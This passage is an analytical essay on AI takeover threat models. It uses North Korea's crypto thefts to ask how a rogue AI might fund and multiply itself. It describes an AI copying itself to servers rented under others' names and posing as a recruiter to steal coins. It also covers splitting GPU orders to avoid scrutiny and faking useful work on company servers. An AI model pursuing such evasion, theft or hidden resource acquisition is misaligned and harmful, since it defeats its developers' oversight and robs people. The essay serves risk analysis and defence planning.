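North Korea also has little left to lose by being caught. The UN had already banned most of its exports, its leaders can deny everything, and an FBI announcement can't end TraderTraitor's operation. An AI might be in a far worse position. If it ran on its developer's computers, exposure would end the operation, because the developer could switch it off, study what it had done and retrain it.

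The comparison is closer if the AI has copied itself elsewhere, as Sable does, or if its developer has published the model for anyone to download. Investigators would then have to find every copy, and even a determined effort might miss a few, especially on servers rented under other people's names. Those copies would be hard to eliminate, but if they had to keep moving and couldn't safely contact their old helpers, they might be too poor to do much harm.

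An AI might also be exposed late, because posing as a recruiter is so closely associated with North Korea that investigators could easily blame Pyongyang for the AI's first few thefts. They would probably discover the mistake eventually by tracing the stolen coins, since an AI would have no reason to mix its money with North Korea's unless it used the same launderers.

### What would $1 billion buy?

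For an AI, the obvious purchase is computing power, because more chips mean more copies of itself. One GPU running for a year is a GPU-year, and

GPU-years = money ÷ (hourly price × 8,760),

since a year has 8,760 hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, one GPU-year costs $17,520 and $1 billion buys about 57,000 of them. Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, so the table also shows half and double that price.

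| Money available | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | 4,000 GPU-years | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 114,000 | 57,000 | 29,000 |
| $3 billion, roughly North Korea's likely net take from Binance | 342,000 | 171,000 | 86,000 |

The top row is there because of Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, which starts out with 2,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour each, those would cost about $35 million a year. North Korea's thefts in 2026, leaving out Binance, averaged about $30 million each before freezes and fees, so one theft of that size could pay for most of a year of Sable's initial computing power.

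Even an AI that could pay for the chips would have to rent them without being noticed. If each GPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, running 57,000 of them for a year would take about 85 megawatts of continuous power, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Few companies can supply that many GPUs at once, and they would want to know who the customer was, whether it could pay for the whole contract and quite possibly what it planned to do. A new firm offering to pay with ether from a well-known theft would attract a lot of attention.

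Splitting the order helps. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky points out that customers can rent servers without appearing in person, and that an AI's purchases might look like those of people renting machines to run trading strategies. But at 100 GPUs per order, 57,000 GPUs would take about 570 orders. Christina Chapman's scheme reached 309 companies, so deception on that scale has happened before, but she went to prison. Small, scattered orders are also better suited to running copies of a model on separate machines than to training a large new model, which normally takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

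An AI could avoid the seller by diverting computers that a company already owns. In one of Karnofsky's examples, AIs fake signs of useful work while using a company's servers for themselves. That would save the $1 billion, but the North Korean record offers little evidence about this approach.

### Why hasn't the money made North Korea powerful?

North Korea's net take from theft in 2026 may be worth about a tenth of its annual economic output. The money helps it import fuel and weapons parts, but the country is still poor, under sanctions and dependent on a few friendly neighbours. Billions of dollars haven't brought a state with nuclear weapons anything like dominance, which is some reason to doubt that they would do more for an AI.

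The best reply is that an AI could reinvest the money in a way that North Korea can't. A North Korean hacker takes years to train, and the supply of gifted students is limited. An AI could add workers as fast as it could rent chips. Suppose one GPU can run one copy, and each copy earns $120,000 a year, as the average North Korean IT worker abroad does. After giving half to helpers, the copy would have $60,000 left, enough to rent more than three GPUs. If the new copies earned as much, the number of copies would more than triple every year. Starting from 2,000, it would pass 200,000 in the fourth year.

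The weak assumption is that all 200,000 disguised programmers would do equally well. That is more than sixty times the higher official estimate of North Korea's IT workforce in early 2025, and employers would notice long before the number got that high. If anyone could make $120,000 from a $17,520 chip, legitimate companies would do it too, which would bid up the price of chips and push down the price of the work. Theft is also limited, because few exchanges hold billions in hot wallets and the thieves have already robbed the largest one. An AI might get around these limits if it could do things that no competitor could, but we can't learn from North Korea whether an AI would be that capable.

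Kapoor and colleagues would put more weight on the limits. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They favour a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems safe is only one part. The Binance theft is a reasonable test of their view, although they aren't writing about North Korea.

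The case gives Kapoor and colleagues some support. Companies and governments cut off billions of dollars of the money, Binance covered its customers' losses and the market steadied, even though nobody had prevented the original deception. But the same institutions had been slow to learn. Bybit apparently fell for much the same trick as WazirX, and a year later Drift still had no delay on rule changes. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that this is what they mean by neglect. Someone more worried about AI could reply that institutions that need years to copy a simple safeguard will struggle against an attacker that improves every few months.

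*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own. On that view, a small hostile state using good AI is a likelier danger than an AI that funds itself the way such a state does. North Korea already has launderers and uses chatbots. Karnofsky, by contrast, worries about AIs that have their own goals and don't need a government to put them to work.

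An exchange can use many of the same precautions against a hostile state and an AI that steals to fund itself. A separately enforced limit on payments works the same way whether the intruder is a person in Pyongyang or a program on a rented server. Outside the exchange, the precautions differ. Checks on who rents large numbers of chips do little to stop a hostile state's thefts, because TraderTraitor has managed without large numbers of chips, but they may matter more than anything an exchange does if the danger is an AI that needs to multiply.
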